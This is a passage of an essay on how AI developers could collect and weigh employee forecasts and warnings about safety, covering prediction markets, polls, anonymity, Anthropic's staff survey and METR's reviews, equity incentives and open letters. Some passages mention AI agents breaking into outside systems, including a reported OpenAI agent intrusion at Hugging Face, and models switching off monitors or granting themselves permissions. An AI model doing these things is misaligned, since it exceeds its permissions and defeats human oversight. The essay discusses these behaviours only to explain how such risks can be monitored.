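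In 2022 Gleangen ran a contest about large language models. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which surprised Google's executives much more than it surprised the employees who worked on such models. The contest's questions were about how Google's own models would progress, but the executives needed to know what Microsoft and OpenAI would do. Employees might well have given useful answers about those companies if they had been asked.

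Before Gleangen, Schwarz had tried something closer to safety forecasting at Waymo, the self-driving car company. He asked engineers to forecast how much various projects would improve a measure of collision risk, and showed the results to every senior manager who would meet him. One vice president objected that the forecasts would help different divisions understand the safety data, because his division wanted to restrict such information. Schwarz found no support from management and left.

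Managers sometimes close a prediction market because they dislike its forecast. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management shut down or limited a market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a debacle that they believe most readers would have heard of. They suggest the managers may already have known about the problems and not wanted everyone else to know. A forecast also makes it hard for an executive to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the failure.

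Yagudin and colleagues advised the company that commissioned their review not to adopt an internal prediction market. They are much surer that company markets fail to last than they are about why, but they blame the effort of writing questions that are both clear and useful, clumsy software, and social disruption. They also cite a review of experiments which found that markets combine public information much better than private information. This may be the most serious objection to using markets for safety, because the information executives lack is private to a few employees.

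### Choosing the forecasters

A company can collect probabilities with polls instead of a market. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls and asked them to forecast 261 world events. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll answers. But polls of forecasters working in teams beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent answers and to people with good records, and corrected for typical over- or underconfidence. Pavel Atanasov, who led the study, wrote in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that polls reduced errors by 10% to 20%.

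In the later study by Atanasov and colleagues, polls had only a small advantage over automated markets, and it could have been due to chance. Who made the forecasts mattered much more. The researchers picked the top 2% of forecasters from earlier years, and on 136 new questions these small groups had about 21% lower error than crowds roughly three times their size. In a simulation, two teams totalling 24 to 28 top forecasters did better than more than 300 ordinary ones.

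The researchers chose people for their forecasting records, not their credentials, so the result isn't a reason to favour specialists. Atanasov reports that forecasters who considered themselves experts on a topic weren't reliably more accurate than those who didn't. The result also comes from forecasts about world politics, where everyone can read the same news. If only three people inside a company can open the logs of a contractor pipeline, a mediocre forecaster among them may do better than a brilliant one without access. A developer should probably invite everyone to forecast, and give extra weight to good records only after staff have answered a few dozen questions.

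Averages of many forecasts tend to be too cautious, so researchers often push them away from 50%, a correction that could be dangerous here. The standard formula, at the strength Atanasov and colleagues used for one of their methods, turns 20% into about 14%. This may improve accuracy across a hundred ordinary questions, but it would also make most safety warnings look smaller. Executives should see the uncorrected answers too.

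Polls are easier for nervous employees to use than markets, because entering a number takes a minute and needs no trading skill. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that asking people what they believed added information that market prices had missed. A company that already runs a market could still benefit from a short poll.

### Hiding names in a small group

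A poorly designed system can expose someone who enters only a number. Suppose ten people on a team have answered and their average is 4%. An eleventh person returns from holiday and answers, raising the average to 9%. Her manager can multiply 11 by 9, subtract 10 times 4, and learn that she answered 59%.

A live market has the same weakness, since the price jumps when somebody trades and colleagues may notice who was at her desk. The company can fix this by publishing results only on fixed dates, and only for groups of at least, say, 20 people. But then a team of six can't have its own forecast, even if it knows the most. The company could combine it with neighbouring teams, but that would mix six informed answers with many uninformed ones.

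Scoring also makes anonymity harder, because somebody has to connect each person's answers over several months. An outside firm could do this by giving each person a lasting code name, as a hotline can. Public league tables and prizes, which motivated staff at Google, would have to use the code names too or be dropped. If the firm knows the real names, the system is confidential but not anonymous.

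### Forecasts that change what they predict

A useful warning may turn out to be wrong because the company acts on it. Google had planned to hire a senior executive but had failed to do so for six quarters, and traders there gave the plan a low probability of success. At a company meeting, a manager joked about being outraged by the lack of "brown-nosing", then announced that the company had changed its plans. Google made the hire that quarter, so anyone who had kept betting against it would have lost.

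A safety forecast can look wrong because it led someone to fix the problem. If staff forecast a 30% chance that a filter will fail, executives may fix the pipeline and prevent the failure. Under squared-error scoring, an engineer who answered 30% then gets a penalty of 0.09, while a colleague who answered 5% gets 0.0025 and looks like the better forecaster. After a few rounds, people may learn to give low estimates.

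One solution is to ask what will happen if the company changes nothing, and to cancel the question if it acts. Another is to ask about existing facts that nobody has checked, such as whether auditors will find that a filter was off at some point last year. Executives can't change what happened last year, so the forecast can still be scored fairly if they act on it.

Employees could also change the outcomes they are forecasting. Someone who has bet heavily that an incident will happen has a reason to delay a fix, which is a good argument for keeping prizes small.

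### Can a manager push the number down?

Suppose a manager who wants a launch to go ahead sells shares that pay 1 if a serious incident occurs, until their price falls from 0.30 to 0.05. Anyone who still believes the risk is 30% can then pay 0.05 for a share they value at 0.30. Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that the prospect of such bargains encourages other traders to get better information, so a manipulator can make a market more accurate. Hanson, Oprea and David Porter had earlier found in a laboratory experiment that manipulators didn't reduce accuracy.

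Later work was less reassuring. In experiments, Lian Jian and Rahul Sami found that the effect of manipulation depended on how much the participants' private information overlapped. Cowgill and Zitzewitz, who summarise this research, point out that Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on unbiased traders who are able and willing to trade, and a company may have few. If four people know the state of a pipeline and three of them report to the manager, they may all leave a mispriced contract alone, because a raffle ticket is little reward for betting against the boss.

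In a poll, unlike a market, nobody can profit by correcting a manipulated forecast, but using the median gives some protection. If 16 people honestly answer 30% and five others agree to answer 0%, the mean falls to 23% while the median stays at 30%. The conspirators would need a majority to control the median. But the median also hides the answer of a single engineer who says 90% because she has seen the empty log. A company could publish both the median and the number of people who answered above 50%, though five conspirators could inflate that count just as easily.

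### When staff bet outside the company

Anyone who knows what an AI developer is about to do can also bet on public markets such as Polymarket. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* points out that these markets have courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets make prices more accurate. But Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the bets. Wired's report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, also mentioned 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts since March 2023, but a bet's good timing doesn't prove that an employee made it.

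Three months later, American prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer based in Switzerland, with fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that Spagnuolo used confidential data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket under the alias "AlphaRaccoon". According to Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026), the bets were on who would top Google's list of the year's most popular searches, and the futures regulator filed a civil complaint the same day. Fortune (2026) reports that Spagnuolo could face up to 50 years in prison.

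These cases concern profit rather than safety, but they bear on whether employees could warn the public by betting. A bet that a company will have an accident doesn't show what is wrong, and it looks the same whether the person wants to raise an alarm or make money. The alias didn't keep prosecutors from naming a suspect. California's SB 53 protects disclosures only to certain recipients, and a public market isn't one of them.

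An internal forecast can also leak. If staff put the chance of a delayed launch at 70%, everyone who sees that number has information that outside traders would pay for. Google avoided running markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. A developer could show safety forecasts only to executives, the board and an outside evaluator, but employees who never see the results may doubt that anyone reads them. Showing staff the less sensitive results after each question closes would be a reasonable compromise.

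### Four questions a developer could ask now

No AI developer has publicly documented a programme of internal forecasts about safety events. Schwarz reports that Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, announced an internal prediction market there in 2024 with a "focus on decision-makers", but his account of the announcement doesn't mention safety. Google's contest covered technical milestones and products. Anthropic has also surveyed 16 employees about whether a danger threshold was near, which differs from scoring many forecasts over time.

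A developer could start with a poll of four questions, all of which somebody could settle within six months.

| Question | Who settles it | What to do if the forecast is high |
|---|---|---|
| Will auditors who check 50 randomly chosen ways of reaching the company's models find one where a required filter was off for more than seven days in the past year? | Internal auditors | Check the newest pipelines at once |
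| Will an AI agent enter an outside computer system without permission during a test in the next six months? | Security team, with an outside evaluator reading its incident log | Inspect the test environments before running more tests |
| Will the company release a model in the next six months before staff finish every test that its safety framework requires? | Auditors comparing release dates with test records | Have the board review the launch schedule |
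| Will a model switch off a monitor or give itself new permissions during a long unsupervised experiment in the next six months? | Reviewers reading the records of a random sample of experiments | Shorten the experiments or add supervision |

The first question would have suited the storage engineer before she found the empty log. The last would let the researcher's colleagues show whether they share his worry about weeks of unsupervised work, but their answers would not determine how much risk the company should accept.

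If 500 employees spent three minutes on each question, the poll would take 100 hours of staff time. Writing the questions, running the audits and settling disputed cases would probably take longer. The audits would be useful even without the poll, because they would count unreported problems.

Before the first poll, the company should decide which results would require it to act, so that staff can expect a response. For example, an executive might have to answer in writing within two weeks whenever the median passes 20% or at least five people answer above 50%. The company would also need to find out why forecasters gave high numbers. It could invite them to leave details through the anonymous hotline, or in an escrowed report that stays sealed until someone else describes the same problem.

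## What happened when Anthropic asked staff whether a danger threshold was near?

In early 2026 Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about whether its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was close to a danger threshold in its RSP. Five gave answers suggesting that it was. Anthropic sent them direct messages to ask why, and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model was close to the threshold.

A model would cross this threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Such a model could help build more dangerous models faster than people can check them. Anthropic had expected to rule this out with tests, but Opus 4.6 did too well on them. On one set of research tasks it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that Anthropic had chosen as the level of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic explained in the model's system card, which describes its tests,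 that it was therefore relying mainly on staff impressions and the survey.

A "yes" would have required little new from Anthropic. Crossing the threshold required a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing bad goals. Anthropic had already promised to write such a report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to depend on judgments like this one. But the survey was also the main support for a broader claim in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

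### Eleven, three and two

Anthropic surveyed staff on whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it carry out long tasks). It deliberately included people in general research and infrastructure roles. Some of their experience was with versions of Opus 4.6 that preceded the final one.

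Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the full results from the system card in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Eleven people said a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Several of the five who said likely or already possible gave other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection.

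In the Risk Report, Anthropic summed this up by saying that no participant thought the model met the threshold "as defined". It then told METR, which was reviewing the report, that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up and "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but an answer to a different question doesn't show that this person thought the model fell short of the threshold. METR suggested saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

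The system card included the original split and reported that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. The summary in the Risk Report did not mention that almost a third of the group had first answered differently.

### METR's objections

METR published two versions of its review in May 2026, one of the report as Anthropic had released it and one that assumed Anthropic would make some corrections. In its summary of the first, METR treats the miscounted answer as a significant problem.

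It had a more basic objection to the choice of answers. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 49% would have ticked the same box. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism and argues that somebody who puts the chance at 10% has not ruled the threshold out, which is surely right for a threshold that is supposed to give early warning.

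METR also thought the wording might lead people towards a reassuring answer. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed stricter safeguards. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR rated this a minor issue, and did not think it improper to tell people what the survey was for.

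It also rated the one-sided follow-up as minor, because people may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. But the follow-up would be a problem even without that pressure. Suppose one in five of the worrying answers and one in five of the reassuring answers are misunderstandings. With five worrying answers and eleven reassuring ones, about one worried person and two reassured people are mistaken. If the company contacts everyone and corrects all the mistakes, the number of worried people rises from five to about six. If it contacts only the five, the number falls to four. Anthropic had a good reason to question inconsistent answers, but it should have looked for them among the other eleven as well. For example, estimates of how much the model raised people's productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, and anyone near the top of that range who called a replacement unlikely would have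 been worth contacting.

The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and all had sincerely said no, their answers would be weak evidence about the rest of the staff. If 17% of employees believed the model met the threshold, a random group of 16 would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

METR also doubts whether staff can judge such things at all, but its evidence suggests they may err in the opposite direction. In a METR (2025) trial, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than Opus 4.6. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have overestimated Opus 4.6, and the true risk would be lower than their answers implied.

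METR saw no reason to think the messages had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had read only summaries of them. It also agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based largely on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the original report. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review but allowed METR to publish it without redactions.

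### What a median hides

The survey didn't collect exact probabilities, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose five of the 16 put the chance that the model meets the threshold at 60%, and the other eleven put it at 5%. The median is 5%, but the mean is (5 × 60 + 11 × 5) ÷ 16, or about 22%. If extra safeguards are justified whenever the chance is above 10%, an executive who sees only the median won't add them, while one who sees the mean will.

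The mean isn't always the better guide. If the five misread the question, 5% is probably closer to the truth, but if they are the people who have given the model its hardest research tasks, 60% may be. The mean also hides the disagreement, because it would be the same if all sixteen people had answered 22%. All sixteen answers fit on one line, so an executive should see every one.

A count of people above 50% can leave out even more. Suppose the five talk to a colleague and each lowers their estimate from 60% to 45%. The company can truthfully report that none of the 16 thinks the model probably meets the threshold. But the mean is still 17.5%, and five people think there is a nearly even chance that it does.

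### Why this was not anonymous forecasting

Anthropic chose the experts it surveyed and knew how each had answered, since otherwise it could not have messaged the five. Only employees who ticked "likely" had to be ready to defend their answer to a colleague. Even without any pressure, people who know this may tick "unlikely" to avoid having to do so.

Nobody could check whether the staff's answers were right, because Anthropic did not announce a test that would show whether anyone could get Opus 4.6 to replace a researcher by May.

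Knowing the names did help Anthropic discover that people had understood the question differently. If the answers had been fully anonymous, the company would have had five worrying numbers and no way to ask about them. Code names would have kept most of this benefit.

### A better question

A redesigned survey should start with something people can observe. For example, the company could take 20 week-long tasks that entry-level researchers recently finished and have the model attempt them three months after the survey, with the best tools then available. Reviewers would compare the results without knowing who did the work. The company would ask staff, "What is the probability that the reviewers will rate the model's work at least as good as the researcher's on 16 or more of the 20 tasks?"

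The tasks should be as vague as they were when researchers first received them. In the original survey, staff thought Opus 4.6 was bad at managing itself on ambiguous week-long tasks and at understanding the organisation's priorities. A trial with clear instructions would hide both weaknesses and make the model look more capable than it is. The company would also have to keep the model from seeing the finished work.

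| | Survey of early 2026 | Redesigned survey |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest answer | Below 50% | 0.1%, with any higher percentage allowed |
| Participants | 16 chosen staff | 160 staff picked at random, plus the heaviest users as a separate group |
| Wording | Presented as a way to rule stricter safeguards in or out | Neutral title and question |
| Names | Known to Anthropic | Held by an outside firm, which uses code names |
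| Follow-up | The five worrying respondents | Everyone with inconsistent answers, in either direction |
| Published result | A statement that nobody thought the model met the threshold | Every answer, before and after follow-up |

METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording, and either a "very unlikely" option for probabilities below 1% or letting participants enter their own percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to describe how long participants had used the model and what access they had. Mowshowitz wondered how many people would have had to say yes to compel Anthropic to act, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published an answer.

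Even this survey would miss an important danger. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing a single researcher. Models could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, making progress several times faster while people still chose the direction. The company should therefore also ask staff how fast they expect its models to improve over the next six months compared with a fixed earlier period.

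### Later surveys, and a new threshold

In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed a better sample of 130 employees, about eight times as many as before, but the question was about personal productivity rather than danger. According to The Decoder, their median estimate was that the company's next major model, Mythos Preview, multiplied their output by four, though Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day as before, but calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain.

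By October, staff were voting in informal Slack polls by adding emoji to a message. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they estimated, on average, that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Slack normally shows who added each emoji, so these polls were probably even less anonymous than the survey.

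Anthropic had meanwhile replaced the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July. A model now crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects its overall progress to be double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation by AI is a plausible reason. This addresses METR's point about acceleration, and measurements can help settle whether a model has crossed the threshold.

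A cutoff of two, like a cutoff of 50%, can hide how close an estimate is to it. In its public Risk Report for August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up progress significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the company might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

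### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR published this review on 5 November alongside a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, and examined the company's data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models.

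METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

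This makes part of the February Risk Report look out of date. Anthropic wrote there, with low confidence, that progress had been relatively steady over the past year or so. The 16 employees may well have been right that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher, but progress was probably already speeding up when they answered.

The figure of two also seems inconsistent with staff feeling 12 times faster. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, suggests how both could be true. A model's capability depends on both computing power and methods, so doubling overall progress without extra computing power requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this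 to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. Her estimate is close to what staff reported, but it is uncertain enough that the match could be a coincidence.

METR was more open about disagreement than Anthropic had been in February. It attributed the main conclusion to most of its team, not all, and said that a rate of 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised it. Readers still can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster.

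In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the new threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Because expectations are now enough to meet the threshold, forecasts by the people who build those models could directly affect the decision, and Anthropic would have good reason to collect them more carefully than it did in February.

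## Can money, management or a faction capture employees' voices?

Nine days after Anthropic said it had met its new threshold, its shares began trading on the stock market. Its employees now hold an estimated $232 billion of stock, an average of about $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*). If their forecasts led the company to add stricter safeguards, its growth might slow, so an employee with that much stock might keep quiet about a danger or convince themselves that it is small. Managers and groups of colleagues with a cause of their own can also influence what staff say.

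### Why nearly all of OpenAI's staff backed Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned late on Tuesday.

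The employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The investors had not yet paid, and Fortune (2023) described the deal as "as good as dead" without Altman. It was back on track once he returned. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that the sale could reach $1 billion or more. Split equally among employees, $1 billion would have been about $1.3 million each.

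Some employees admitted that money mattered. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises Business Insider interviews in which one employee said that Altman wasn't the best CEO but that millions of dollars were at stake. A former employee called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match pay, and one employee doubted that the company would replace their lost equity.

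But money can't easily explain why the last few hundred people signed. By then, one more signature could hardly affect the share sale. If it raised the chance of the sale by 0.1 percentage points, it was worth about $2,000 to someone with $2 million at stake. Refusing could be worse for an employee than losing $2,000, because only 23 people refused and colleagues could notice whose names were missing. Money may have made people want the letter to succeed and press others to sign, while fear of standing out may have led the remaining people to sign.

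Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, gives several reasons why employees supported his return in an interview in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She says employees heard they had only two options, to bring Altman back at once or see the company destroyed. Some were about to make a lot of money, while others loved their team or cared about their work. She also says that some had seen Altman retaliate against critics and feared what he would do to them if he stayed in power.

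Even people with serious doubts about Altman signed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to fire him, had earlier written the board a memo accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying". Fortune (2026) reports that Sutskever later testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. According to Sarkariforms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, the safety researcher Rosie Campbell testified that she signed because she feared staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

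Managers also tried to influence staff that weekend. Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who fired Altman, testified that the board heard reports of Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired the following April, did not sign the letter and said there was pressure to. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI #8* that a large share of those who refused had left within about six months. Some may have left because they disagreed with the company's direction, so their departures don't prove that anyone punished them.

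Much of this testimony comes from people with reasons to criticise Altman. Toner and McCauley had to defend their decision to fire him, and Elon Musk's lawyers presented McCauley's and Campbell's testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied to Toner that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. He also said an independent review had found the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or security. Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI never showed the full review to employees or the public.

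Taylor's 95% figure is accurate, but it doesn't show that 95% of employees trusted Altman. A secret ballot run by an outside firm would have been much better evidence, because nobody could have known who voted against him.

The episode also shows how a warning can fail after it reaches the right people. In October 2023 two senior executives privately told the board that they couldn't trust Altman, and sent screenshots as evidence. The board believed them and fired him. But it told almost nobody in advance and explained little afterwards, so most employees had to judge the decision without seeing the evidence. The secrecy may have protected the executives, but it also helped Altman's supporters portray the firing as baseless.

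### Do shares make employees keep quiet?

Some evidence from other companies suggests that giving employees shares discourages warnings. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines stock options at American companies accused of misleading investors about their finances. These options let an employee buy shares later at a fixed price, so they become more valuable as the share price rises. False accounts usually push the price up, so an employee with options gains as long as nobody finds out.

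The companies gave ordinary employees more stock options during the years of misreporting than in other years, and more than similar companies gave. Their grants averaged 2.44% of shares where no whistleblower came forward and 1.37% where an employee did.

In a published discussion of the study, the accounting researcher Richard Sloan called this evidence "largely circumstantial" and said it left other explanations open. For example, a struggling company might pay in options because it is short of cash, and might also have a stronger motive to falsify its accounts. A company with a soaring share price might use options simply because they are a popular way to pay. Neither explanation would mean that managers were trying to buy silence, although the options could still have that effect.

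Shares might also encourage people to speak up, because owners lose money when a problem grows. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out this argument but contrasts it with research suggesting that options and shares that can be sold freely reduce whistleblowing. How soon people can sell could matter a great deal. An employee who must hold her shares for ten years will probably lose money from any disaster she fails to report, whereas one who can sell next month may avoid the loss.

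At Anthropic, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and will be able to sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Suppose an engineer with $10 million of stock learns of a danger just before she can sell the second batch, worth $3.5 million. If news of the danger would cut the share price by 10% for a few months, staying quiet until she has sold would save her $350,000. But if an accident later halved the price for good, she would lose $2.75 million on the $5.5 million of stock she still held. Financially, she would do better to report the danger only if she thought doing so would reduce the chance of the accident by at least 13 percentage points.

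That calculation applies only to warnings that become public. If the engineer privately reports that a filter is off and somebody turns it back on, the share price probably won't move, and she has protected her own investment. Selling while she knows something important that investors don't could also be illegal. Equity is therefore a stronger reason to keep quiet in public than inside the company. It could still make executives less willing to act on her report if acting meant delaying a profitable model.

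Wealth can also make employees more willing to speak up. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees had more than $10 million in stock at the offering price. Someone with that much money can afford to lose her job. That lowers *C*, the expected cost of speaking in the earlier calculation, although any shares she would forfeit by leaving raise it. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This reduces what they personally gain from a high share price, but they may still want a high price so that they can give more to the causes they support.

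Going public has other effects that may help. Listed companies have to tell investors about important risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American law also protects employees of listed companies who report that their employer has misled investors. If a listed developer told investors that it filtered all traffic, the storage engineer might have legal protection for reporting the gap even though she isn't a covered employee under SB 53.

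### When the boss signs too

In June 2024, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and eleven other current and former employees signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or retaliate against critics by interfering with money they have already earned.
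2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let these people raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

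Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who gave his name. The anonymous signatures were evidence of the fear that the letter described, or at least of what people then believed about the risks of signing.

The letter said little about specific dangers. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying news coverage was about Microsoft's early test of GPT-4. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might have prevented the signatories from saying more. They may also have had no hidden danger to reveal, since people can reasonably want a way to report dangers before they have seen any.

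*Pacing the Frontier* was published on 28 July 2026, and 1,324 employees of AI companies had signed it by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

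Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

A signature is weaker evidence of what an employee believes when the boss has also signed. Suppose 300 of a developer's 1,000 employees are seriously worried about AI. If management opposes a letter, perhaps 2% of the worried employees and 0.1% of the others will sign it. That makes about seven signatures, roughly 90% of them from worried employees. If the CEO signs instead, and the same 300 employees are worried, perhaps 15% of them and 7% of the others will sign. The letter then gets about 94 signatures, fourteen times as many, but fewer than half come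 from worried employees.

The figures suggest that staff were under little pressure to sign. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count from the evening of publication, when 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn, and some people may not have heard about the letter yet. Still, when nine out of ten colleagues haven't signed, nobody stands out by refusing, unlike at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's higher share could reflect its CEO's example or its efforts to hire people who worry about AI.

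Managers may have influenced the wording more than the number of signatures. In 2024 the signatories asked the companies to change their own behaviour, whereas in 2026 they asked the government to build something, which required no immediate sacrifice from their employers. The 2026 signatories didn't criticise any company by name, even though OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

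Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, welcomed the letter but accused it of "softpedaling". He objected to the opening claim that a better future was possible but "not guaranteed", because many experts think AI could destroy civilisation. He argued that engineers who thought a bridge had even a small chance of killing everyone on it would not begin by praising the commutes it could provide. He would have preferred a sentence saying that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

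Zvi agreed with much of this but thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures. He considered the letter's vagueness deliberate and, on balance, wise. He is probably right if the aim was to persuade the White House that concern is widespread. But wording that satisfies more people reveals less about what each of them believes. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Yet Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also signed, wrote that survival required companies to coordinate to slow down.

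The executives' support doesn't prove that they captured the letter, and it doesn't make the warning worthless. They may share their employees' fears, and a request for a coordinated slowdown is more credible when the people who would have to slow down support it. But a letter that managers helped to write can't show whether employees are afraid to disagree with them. What the same employees said about their own company's decisions would be better evidence of that.

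### Letting colleagues know they are not alone

Open letters are good at correcting mistaken beliefs about what colleagues think. Most of the silent employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed believed that others were keeping quiet about the same problem. A private report does nothing to change this, because only the recipient learns of it. An open letter lets everyone see who agrees and know that others can see it too.

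This was the main purpose of "We Will Not Be Divided", a 2026 letter on military AI. It said that the US government was trying to divide the companies by making each one fear that the others would give in, and that this strategy works only "if none of us know where the others stand". *Pacing the Frontier* seems to have had a similar effect. Nanda, who had been the only named current employee on the 2024 letter, now signed alongside more than a thousand others and said he was glad that staff at the companies agreed.

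The organisers of a letter could protect early signers by collecting names in secret and publishing them only after, say, 200 people have signed, so that nobody risks appearing on a list of five. This works less well for letters that almost everyone signs, because then the people in danger are those who refuse. Someone also has to hold the secret list, and the company might try to get it.

A letter is a poor way to measure opinion, however. Everyone signs the same text, so it doesn't show how worried each signer is. Nor does it show why others didn't sign, since they may have disagreed, been afraid or been on holiday. An anonymous poll of the same workforce could measure how likely employees think a loss of control is and whether they think the company should slow down now. But a poll doesn't commit anyone to anything, and a CEO can ignore a median response more easily than a thousand named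 employees.

### Google's ethics council and the military letter

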